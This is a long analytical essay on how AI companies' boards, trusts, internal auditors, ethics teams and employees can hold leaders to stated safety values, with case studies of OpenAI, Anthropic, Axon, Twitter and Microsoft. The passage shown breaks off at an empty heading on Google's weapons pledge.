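
Several people in the product manager study said that their rewards depended on shipping products, so changing the rewards is an obvious remedy. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which good documentation of how models perform had become part of some employees' performance targets, which kept people doing a tedious job. Before that, documentation had mostly depended on individual enthusiasm. But such targets reward producing documents, and other employees in the same review worried that the paperwork was becoming an exercise in compliance.

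Executives' pay seldom includes anything similar. Haggerty's *AI in Incentive Plans* describes a review by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer of about 2,500 annual shareholder filings by US public companies in 2026. Only 58 companies, about 2 percent, mentioned AI in their executives' incentives, and most of those rewarded executives for adopting it. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social target with a target for using AI, worth about 5 percent of the annual incentive plan. A few companies included governance, such as one that assessed an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI and managing its risks. Most of these companies presumably use AI rather than develop it.

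Haggerty warns that a target for deploying AI may reward managers for installing tools that nobody uses. Safety targets could go wrong in the same way. A manager paid by the number of reviews completed has a reason to favor easy ones, and a manager paid for having few reported incidents has a reason to discourage reports.

In a letter to shareholders, Microsoft's pay committee praised chief executive Satya Nadella for growth through "innovation, security, and quality", according to Windows Central. The achievements reported alongside this praise included 15 percent revenue growth and 100 million monthly users of the company's Copilot apps. It isn't clear from the praise how much less Nadella would have been paid if security had been poor.

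For many employees at frontier developers, shares matter more than any bonus. OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees receive an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*), while its chief executive, Sam Altman, holds no equity. Shares give employees a stake in avoiding a disaster that would ruin the company, but also in beating competitors to the next release. A safety bonus worth a few percent of salary would offset little of the loss if a delay lowered the value of their shares.

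## Can boards, trusts and internal auditors hold leaders to the values?

The people who write a company's stated values can usually rewrite them. In 2025, OpenAI's leaders removed persuasion from the company's safety framework, and Google's leaders dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. Leaders' support may get employees to follow a policy, but it can't stop the leaders from abandoning it. Preventing that requires someone who knows what the leaders are doing and can overrule or dismiss them.

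In an ordinary company, the board is responsible for holding leaders to the company's values. The board appoints the chief executive, but shareholders elect the board, and directors who give up a large profit for a principle risk a lawsuit. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis on Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Gadinis argued that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum.

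OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, are public benefit corporations, a legal form meant to free directors from this bind. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The form lets directors put the purpose first but rarely requires it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding, not members of the public, can sue over how directors strike this balance. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Both companies have therefore added a separate body with power over the board.

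### Why OpenAI's board could not dismiss Sam Altman

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and when it set up a business to raise money, the non-profit kept control. The non-profit's board had a duty to the mission of making AI benefit humanity. Investors could not vote on its members, not even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion. In November 2023 the board had six members, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

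*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back as chief executive four days after OpenAI's board dismissed him, and that most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out. The board still had the same legal power, but more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Investors were also about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose a great deal of money if the company collapsed. If the directors had refused to reinstate Altman, they might have lost almost all of the company's staff.

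The four directors had also given employees little reason to take their side, since they offered no examples of what Altman had concealed. Helen Toner, one of them, gave some on a podcast in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If her account is right, the board was relying on Altman for the facts it needed to judge him even before the dispute began.

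An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. The crisis is therefore a poor test of whether a board can enforce a particular safety promise. It is better evidence that dismissing a leader works only if enough employees and investors will carry on without that person. It also complicates the case for giving employees more power, because they used their bargaining power to reverse a decision by the board, which was responsible for the mission. Many of them may have believed, however, that the board was the greater threat to the mission.

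### What the restructuring kept and changed

OpenAI later proposed to end the non-profit's control of the business, leaving the non-profit mainly to give out charitable grants. Any new structure had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, and the company settled on a different structure in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation and dropped the old cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director of the business.

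The agreement with California also gave the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt the release of a model, even if it meets the company's own safety thresholds. The committee could therefore still object to a model that passed after OpenAI weakened its Preparedness Framework. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general described, the business's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions.

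In an ordinary launch, though, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough, on the advice of the internal Safety Advisory Group. To stop a release, the committee has to notice a problem and step in. But halting one release is less drastic than dismissing Altman, and employees are less likely to threaten to resign over it.

The same people also hold many of the seats on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, may attend meetings of the commercial board but not vote. Aprill thought the settlement was stronger than the earlier proposals, but pointed out that OpenAI has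 to publish so little that outsiders can hardly judge its governance.

The settlement may not last in its present form. In a June report on a Harvard paper about both companies' structures, one expert suggested that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the settlement if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price (Fortune, 2026). The attorneys general could refuse, so the settlement is better protected than most stated values.

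### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and holds a special share that lets it elect and remove certain directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Trustees would also receive advance notice of certain important decisions by the board. The board has since grown to seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust first became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

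The trustees in October 2026 were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' involvement could either protect the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

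In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and disclosed a second centre of power. The table shows who controls what, based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Who fills a majority of board seats |
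| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| A | Public investors, and the co-founders | The other 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in Anthropic, and can do so without losing a say over the F share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the A shareholders. The F share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, public investors can't outvote the founders on anything the F share covers.

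This structure protects the mission well against investors who demand that the company abandon a costly safety measure. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's stock market debut in November raised $81.3 billion. The investors who supplied that money can't elect any director against the wishes of the founders and the trust. The structure gives much less protection if the founders want to abandon the measure, because only the directors chosen by the trust could then stand in their way.

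The trustees can't order the company to hold back a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management, so they rely on giving advice and choosing directors. Frazier found nothing in the filing that requires executives to leave the decision on a dangerous model to the board.

The trust can also lose its majority when one of its seats is empty. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) listed the directors in early October, shortly before the filing. One of the trust's four seats was empty, so its directors had three of the six votes. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so a delay in filling a seat could give the deciding vote to the person the trust exists to oversee.

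It is also unclear how hard it would be to remove the trust. Fortune's June report described a "kill switch" that a supermajority of investors could use. The certificate of incorporation that loops examined gave shareholders no way to override the trust without its consent, so loops inferred that the mechanism was in the trust agreement, which is not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the later filing, concluded that the founders could overrule the trust if employees joined them. Employees would then decide a serious dispute, as they did at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also thought the trust looked suited to good corporate governance in general rather than to AI safety. None of the four trustees in October had made a career in AI.

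### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic had already changed its most demanding promise by the time it filed. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a version that drops the unconditional promise to pause and separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do. TIME magazine reported that Anthropic would now consider a delay if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

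Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody for the company to stop training models while competitors raced on. In the new policy, Anthropic argues at greater length that if careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also promised to publish more detailed safety plans and regular reports on the risks of its models.

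The argument is serious, since a pause by one company might do little to lower the total risk. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. The new condition is also hard for an outsider to check, because it depends on what the company's leaders believe about their lead and about the danger. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, warned in TIME that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never reach a point that sets off an alarm. A few months later, the Future of Life Institute called on Anthropic to reverse the change.

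Anthropic has since applied the same reasoning to proposals for slowing down AI development. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort.

The company's governance did little to slow the revision. Under the policy then in force, the board had to consult the trust before approving changes, but the trustees could not veto them. The directors they had chosen were not yet a majority, so the case can't show what a board with a trust-appointed majority would do when the founders want to weaken a promise. Such a board might well have agreed with Kaplan. Trustees and directors must promote the long-term benefit of humanity, and that purpose is so broad that it gives them little reason to defend any particular promise, since a person can sincerely believe that staying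 in the race serves it better than pausing.

### Axon's ethics board

Some companies ask outsiders for advice without giving them any power, and the advice can still change a decision about a product. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. Its members included academics, civil liberties advocates and people with experience of policing. They could examine planned products and publish their views, but could not block a launch. In 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on body cameras because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed.

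It failed three years later. Axon consulted the board about a small trial in which police would fly drones armed with Tasers in situations where an officer might otherwise use a gun. The members voted eight to four against it. Then, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members pleaded with the company to hold back, but on 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools, which went far beyond the trial the board had rejected.

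Nine of the twelve members resigned. They wrote in a public statement that they had lost faith in Axon as a responsible partner and that the drones had no realistic chance of preventing mass shootings. Smith paused the project within days of announcing it. The resignations drew worldwide coverage and probably contributed to the pause, but many other people had criticised the plan as soon as it appeared, so it is hard to say how much the resignations mattered.

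Axon then set up a new advisory group, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compare people's faces with a watch list, the Associated Press reported. The old ethics board's greatest success, keeping this technology off Axon's cameras, had lasted about six years. Smith described the test as early research and not a product launch. Barry Friedman, who had led the old board, told the Associated Press that nobody should use such technology without clear evidence of its benefits.

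An advisory board can change decisions while the company is willing to listen. When it isn't, members can embarrass the company by resigning, but each can do so only once, and the company then chooses their replacements. Axon's board had more influence than many because it could publish its advice. A board that works in secret can't easily show the public what advice the company has ignored.

### How internal audit would work

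Directors, trustees and advisers all rely on information from the company, and Toner complained that OpenAI's board had received the wrong information. Banks and other large companies usually address this problem with internal audit, an in-house unit, independent of the teams it checks, that reports to the board on whether controls work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should have one too, to give boards a more accurate picture of risk and to give whistleblowers someone to contact. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (December 2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what this would involve.

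An internal audit unit must be independent to be useful. A chief audit executive leads it and reports directly to the board, which approves the audit plan. Auditors' rewards shouldn't depend on launches, and someone who moves from a safety team into audit should wait before checking controls they helped design. A company can hire an outside firm to do the whole job, but must then share its most sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues prefer to keep the chief audit executive inside the company and bring in specialists for particular audits.

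The auditors next decide what to examine, starting from the worst things that could happen. In one example from Gomez and colleagues, a customer uses the company's model in a catastrophic cyberattack. The auditors trace how that could happen and list the controls at each step. Tests should reveal that the model is capable of such an attack, and whoever approves the release should take the results into account. Filters should block dangerous requests, monitoring should catch those that get through, and a response team should contain the damage. The auditors could audit any of these controls. In a sample plan, they spend 100 days on the tests in the first quarter, 100 days on the filters in the second, and 80 days on the response team in the third.

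An audit of these controls can examine the model's own behaviour, security and monitoring systems, or decision-making procedures, and the choice affects how long its findings stay useful. Auditing the model's behaviour gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce experts and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as users find new ways around the safeguards. Security and monitoring systems change more slowly. Decision-making procedures change least and cost least to audit, since most of the work is reading documents and interviewing people. They also bear most directly on whether leaders keep their word. But an auditor who looked only at procedures could approve a well-run committee that relied on a worthless test.

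For each control, the auditors ask whether its design could achieve its purpose and whether it operates as designed. Suppose a company promises that a safety group will review every major model before release. Auditors might check the design by asking whether the group receives test results early enough to object. They could check the operation by comparing review and launch dates for the last five releases and asking staff what happened when a review conflicted with a launch date. Together, these checks can catch both forms of decoupling, in which reviews never happen or come too late to affect the release.

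An audit's conclusions depend on what the auditors can see. Organisation charts and policies show only what the company intends, so auditors also need interviews and incident records to learn what people do. Gomez and colleagues cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Checking a model's safeguards may require access to system logs or the model, and a leak of either could be disastrous. The company can reduce that risk by limiting access to time-limited, monitored sessions in a secure room. If it still refuses access, the auditors should lower the assurance level of their conclusion from "reasonable" to "limited" and explain why.

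The auditors then report to management and the board. In one sample finding, the company had deleted records of conversations under its normal retention rules before investigators could study an incident. The auditors rate this a medium risk and recommend keeping flagged conversations longer, for example for 90 days. Management responds with a plan, a deadline and the name of the team responsible. The auditors later ask for evidence that the team has fixed the problem, rather than taking a manager's word for it.

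Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, shows what can happen without that last step. In 2015, its internal auditors found thousands of known security flaws that the company had not fixed. Equifax left several of the auditors' findings unaddressed and never carried out a follow-up audit, US Senate investigators reported in 2019. In 2017, hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the company through a flaw for which a fix already existed.

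Audits would be especially hard to time at a frontier developer. Companies normally audit their high-risk areas once a year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits. They suggest auditing the fastest-changing controls more often, automating checks where possible, and doing quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, such as a release without the required approval. All of this takes time from safety staff, who have to answer the auditors' questions.

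Schuett warns that senior managers can also capture an internal audit unit, and that its value depends on whether its staff can spot bad practices. Even a capable and independent unit has no veto. It can tell the directors that the chief executive released a model without the promised review, but the directors must then decide what to do. At Anthropic, the trust chooses most of the directors who would receive such a report. At a company whose founder controls the board, the report might go to directors who owe the founder their seats.

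### Which companies have internal auditors

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have internal audit departments overseen by board committees, as is normal for large listed companies. Internal auditors at such companies spend much of their time on financial controls, security and legal compliance. Their reports are usually confidential, so the public can't tell, for example, whether Alphabet's auditors have ever tested Google DeepMind's AI safety framework.

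Less is known about the newer companies. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that anyone was checking how frontier developers were governed or whether they complied with their own safety frameworks. Most checks covered narrower questions, such as whether a model had a dangerous ability. Anthropic had an internal stress-testing team review its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. That review resembles an audit of one document. Anthropic's Nasdaq listing doesn't oblige it to go further, because Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require companies to have an internal audit function.

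The EU's code of practice comes closer to requiring an internal auditor. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their management of severe risks works, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. But the code lets each company choose who does the assessing, so a company could pick a team that lacks an internal auditor's independence.

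## What can ethics and safety teams change?

Ethics teams, which include responsible AI and safety teams, are supposed to help a company keep its promises by applying its stated values to each product before release. Internal auditors check whether the company has kept those promises. Ethics teams work closer to the engineers than boards or auditors do, but they rarely control the product.

### From a principle to a release

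Ahlawat and colleagues give the most detailed account of this work. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 ethics staff at eight American technology companies. Most of the interviewees were engineers or product managers.

An ethics team first has to find out what the company is building. Where no formal process existed, staff relied on acquaintances in product teams for news, and one product manager said some release dates were kept secret. The team then has to choose what to examine. Some teams ranked the company's models by risk, or started with models whose output fed many other systems. This was hard when records were poor, and in some cases the original developers had left and nobody fully understood how a model worked.

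Teams then run tests, for example of whether a system works equally well for different groups of people. Companies often don't know their users' race or sex, so some teams used language, region or zip code as a rough substitute. Getting access to the product could also be difficult. One team couldn't query the version that customers would use, so it had to write scripts to scrape its output.

At companies with a formal release review, the product team submitted a risk assessment and test results to ethics staff and senior leaders. The leaders sometimes asked whether the team had cherry-picked its data. Reviewers could require essential changes before release and leave slower ones for a later version. At one company the review was optional at first, and ethics staff went around "banging on virtual doors" to get people to use it. It became compulsory once leaders supported it.

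The hardest part of an ethics team's work is negotiating with the people who own the product. One ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the feature as a selling point, but it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system. Ethics staff who lose such an argument can take it to a sympathetic executive or the company's lawyers, but otherwise the product team decides.

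Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem doesn't interfere with anyone's launch. One team got a fairness metric built into the platform its company used to compare versions of a product, but a member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another". Another interviewee, a scientist who joined a major launch three months before the release date, recalled the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think", even though the company had well-defined ethics guidelines and a release procedure.

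### Who can block a product

Some companies give an internal group the power to block products. Euronews' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), a Reuters report based on interviews with ethics chiefs at Google, Microsoft and IBM, described several products that internal committees had stopped or restricted.

| Committee | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's "Lemonaid" committee, about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers | AI to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to | Unanimous rejection in October 2020, and a halt to all deals involving creditworthiness |
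| Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, more than a dozen top executives and engineers | New services that read people's emotions | Held back |
| Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel, specialists in fields such as human rights and engineering | Software that copies a voice from a short sample | Full release in February 2021 after more than two years of debate, with a check that the speaker had consented |
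| IBM's AI Ethics Board, about 20 department leaders | A client's request for face recognition that spots fevers and face coverings | Rejected |

In the Google Cloud case, the committee changed a business decision. The change was potentially expensive, because the company thought AI credit scoring could become a market worth billions of dollars a year. The committee feared that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination. It did not rule out such work for good, and told the sales team that Google Cloud hoped to build credit products once research on bias had caught up.

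These committees had senior members, which most ethics teams lack, and could consider a deal before anyone had spent months building the product. The people who described the refusals were also responsible for the committees. Outsiders can't tell how strict each committee was without knowing how many proposals it approved.

The idea of a veto is popular among people who do this work. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a workshop at which 13 small groups discussed how to improve an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to stop a project without being overruled on other grounds. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and the workshop didn't test how a veto would work. A company that gave so many people a veto would also need a way to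 handle mistaken objections.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group has no such power, since it only advises the company's leaders on releases.

### Arguments that persuade product teams

Most ethics teams can't give orders, so their influence depends largely on the arguments they make. Ahlawat and colleagues found that three arguments worked: that a law required the change, that the change would improve the product, and that the company was in the middle of a public crisis.

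The legal argument was the strongest. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who says a regulation requires something can "override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), another interview study, may help explain why. It found that most of the AI practitioners interviewed rarely reasoned from values such as fairness, contrary to what the researchers had expected. They thought about legal standards, company policy or the business practices that went with their jobs, so a legal requirement would give them a reason they already accept. Some regarded AI tools as neutral instruments and held the user responsible for the ethics.

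Appealing to product quality works in a similar way. Ali and colleagues interviewed Kate (a pseudonym), a doctoral student who had worked on AI ethics at several companies. She rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. Product teams often feared that ethics work would make their models less accurate, though another interviewee, Dave, said this had not happened in practice.

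During elections, public unrest or a scandal, ethics staff could impose changes that product teams would normally resist, and some of these changes lasted. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content during high-risk periods, and it grew into a broader project. The threat of a scandal can also help. Rakova and colleagues, who did their interviews in late 2019, heard of staff asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

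All three arguments leave gaps. A product manager who worked on fairness told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a problem carried no near-term legal risk, and fixing it would seriously hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Work on problems that affected few users was also hard to justify. One team had to stop working on explaining AI decisions to users and move to legal compliance, and a member felt that it now served the company and not the people using its products.

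The arguments can even lead to bad fixes. A company worried about embarrassing output may block words that refer to particular identities, which protects its reputation but makes those groups disappear from the product. Before public demonstrations of several important products, one company introduced a list of blocked terms so hastily that the list broke other systems.

### Who bears the risk

When ethics teams rely on persuasion, their work depends on particular people. Ali and colleagues interviewed 21 people connected with AI ethics work and four machine-learning staff outside it, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Product teams were usually friendly, but Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large company, said no vice-president wanted to help an ethics team get in the way of somebody's launch.

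An ethics worker without such a sponsor has to decide whether to object alone. Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who found a serious problem near a launch and had to report it without protection. Several interviewees thought the danger was greater for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work. Ayesha, a Black doctoral student who had worked at several technology companies, said that because of her position she had to stay diplomatic when people made hostile comments.

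Frequent reorganisations made this worse, since ethics workers' influence often depended on knowing the right people. An intern at a large company had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects others had already tried.

Before companies created official posts, much responsible AI work was unpaid. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed at 19 organisations, 11 did it outside their official jobs and 14 worked on it alone. Some companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model about to be released. So the volunteers changed how their companies worked, sometimes at risk to their own careers.

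Engineers outside ethics teams describe much the same situation. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) announces the results of *Who Governs the Builders?*, a study led by Alessia Vlasceanu. The engineers she interviewed worked in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. They could name risks in their systems and safeguards they wanted to add, but lacked the authority or time to add them, and said that raising concerns could damage their careers. The study calls the result "compliance theatre", another term for decoupling, in which an organisation signals its commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it. The announcement doesn't give the number of interviews, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings.

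Vlasceanu concludes that more training for engineers won't be enough unless their working conditions change. That is plausible, and it fits experiments in which codes and reminders had weak effects. But interviews alone can't establish it, because the study didn't test the effects of giving people more training or more authority.

The interview studies agree closely on how ethics work fails, even though they cover different years and kinds of staff, which makes their account credible. But the samples may be lopsided, because Rakova et al., Ali et al. and Ahlawat et al. all found some participants through other participants, who may have recommended people with similar views. Ethics workers also see only part of what happens, and many of those interviewed by Ahlawat et al. admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions. Product managers might regard some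 of the reported failures as sensible compromises.

One director at a large technology company, Siva, took a very different view and told Ali and colleagues that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Siva had never consulted its fairness team, and academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms. A company could get better evidence by recording every recommendation its ethics team made, what the product team did about it, and how long the launch was delayed.

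### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter published enough about one dispute to show what an ethics team contributed. In 2018 the company began cropping photos with an algorithm that predicted the most eye-catching point and centred the preview there. The algorithm was trained on records of where people look in a picture. In autumn 2020, users complained that it was biased towards white faces. WHYY's *Twitter announces changes to image cropping amid bias concern* described one photo of Barack Obama and Senator Mitch McConnell whose preview showed only McConnell.

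In *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, Twitter responded that its tests so far had not found racial or gender bias, but that it should have anticipated the potential for harm. It promised more testing and said it was already working to rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

Twitter's ethics team, called META, and researchers who worked on its content models ran the further tests. They joined pictures of people at random and recorded whose face the algorithm chose. An unbiased algorithm would choose each group half the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported a 4 percent difference from that even split in favour of white people over Black people, and 8 percent in favour of women over men. The difference in favour of white people was 7 percent among women and 2 percent among men.

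The researchers also investigated complaints that the algorithm focused on women's bodies, but found no sign of this. In about three of every 100 pictures of either sex, it centred on something other than the head, such as the number on a sports shirt.

Adjusting the algorithm could have evened out the numbers, but the researchers argued that people would still have no say in how they appeared. Twitter concluded that cropping was a decision "best made by people". In March 2021 it began testing uncropped display of ordinary photos in its phone app, and by May it had released the change to everyone.

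This changed a product used by millions of people, but the ethics team was only partly responsible. Before the team published anything, users had found the problem and Twitter had said it would reduce automatic cropping. Twitter also began its trial of full photos two months before the team's results came out, although the team may have shared them internally earlier. The team's clearest contribution was to find a bias that Twitter's earlier tests had missed and to explain why a fairer algorithm would not be enough. The change was also easy for Twitter to accept because users liked seeing whole photos. It would have been a harder test of the team's influence if the fix had lost Twitter users or advertising.

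META's director, Rumman Chowdhury, had worked with Rakova on the interviews in 2019. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company laid off Chowdhury and almost all of her team.

### When a company dissolves the team

Other companies have closed ethics teams without a change of owner. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023, Platformer) reported that Microsoft had laid off its whole ethics and society team while cutting 10,000 jobs. The team once had 30 members, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, but a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to seven. It had recently been looking for risks in Microsoft's plans to add OpenAI's technology to its products.

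Microsoft kept three other groups working on AI risks, including its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. But it lost the team whose job was to connect those rules to product design. According to *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023), the company answered that its product teams now had their own staff accountable for applying its principles.

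Microsoft's approach has some merit. Central ethics teams often struggle to find products to work on, while someone inside a product team hears about its plans early. But that person may report to a manager who wants to launch on time, and has fewer colleagues to turn to in a dispute. Microsoft has not published how often its products were changed or delayed before and after the March 2023 reorganisation, so it is unclear whether the reorganisation weakened its checks.

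In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group building generative AI products. Those who moved kept their expertise, but they now worked for the part of the company whose products they had helped check.

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to research how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI moved the remaining researchers to other teams. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, from unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share. If so, OpenAI broke its pledge, whatever happened to the research afterwards. This is weaker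 evidence about OpenAI's release checks, which were the Preparedness team's job.

*Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using company documents, public statements and reports of governance disputes. Frimpong argues that competition can weaken ethics teams even if a company keeps them and means what it says. Faster development leaves less time for review, and companies divide responsibility among so many departments that no one can insist on a change. He calls this "ethics suppression" to distinguish it from ethics washing.

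The interviews support parts of this account, especially the lack of time. But all four companies faced intense competition, so comparing them can't show that competition was the cause. A company might also weaken its ethics team to save money, or because new leaders never believed in it. Ahlawat and colleagues heard from staff who feared for their jobs during the layoffs of 2023, when investors wanted technology companies to cut costs.

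Companies may also be changing the kind of person they hire. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked jobs in what she calls the responsible technology workforce. Roles focused on ethics, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58 percent of these jobs in 2021 to 8 percent in 2025, while technical roles in compliance came to dominate the field. These shares don't show how many ethics jobs disappeared, but if none did, the number of other jobs would have had to grow to about sixteen times its 2021 level.

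Because compliance staff can point to a law, they may have more success with product teams than the ethicists did. But they have less reason to pursue a harm that no law covers.

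## What happens when employees object or report concerns?

An employee who thinks the company is breaking its stated values and can't persuade the product team has several options. The obvious one is to tell a manager, who may be able to fix the problem but may also be responsible for launching on time. An anonymous internal channel, such as a hotline, hides the employee's name, though in a small team the details of a report can reveal who wrote it. Employees can protest together, which makes it harder to punish any one of them. They can go to a regulator, which may be able to demand documents but can usually act only where a law applies. Speaking publicly attracts attention but may breach a confidentiality agreement. Employees who resign stop contributing to the work, but they can no longer see what the company does next.

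### What software engineers did with their concerns

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about Power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21, on five continents. They let the engineers name their own concerns rather than asking about a principle such as fairness. These concerns included military uses, surveillance, privacy and advertising, and ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether a whole industry should exist. Testing a system for bias doesn't address some of them, such as an objection to the customer who will use it.

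Some engineers raised their concerns or proposed a different design, and others refused the work or left. Their success depended largely on how much power they had. People who needed the salary, or whose right to stay in a country depended on the job, could not easily risk a dispute, and their companies rewarded things other than addressing ethical concerns. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often failed to resolve their concerns. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need collective power to act on ethical problems, as well as training to spot them.

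People with a grievance are more likely to answer a survey like this, so it can't show how common such disputes are. It is better evidence about the obstacles, which resemble those that ethics workers described to Ali and colleagues.

Some concerns never reach a manager because people consider them out of place. For *Power and Play* (2024), Widder and other researchers had three corporate teams and one team of activists play a game designed to start a broad discussion of AI ethics, then compare that discussion with their usual ones. Both hierarchy and ideas about which questions were within the team's "scope" affected what people were willing to criticise. The researchers thought the game was unlikely to change a product directly, but said it might help people find colleagues who shared their doubts, which employees need to do before they can protest together.

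### Google's weapons pledge

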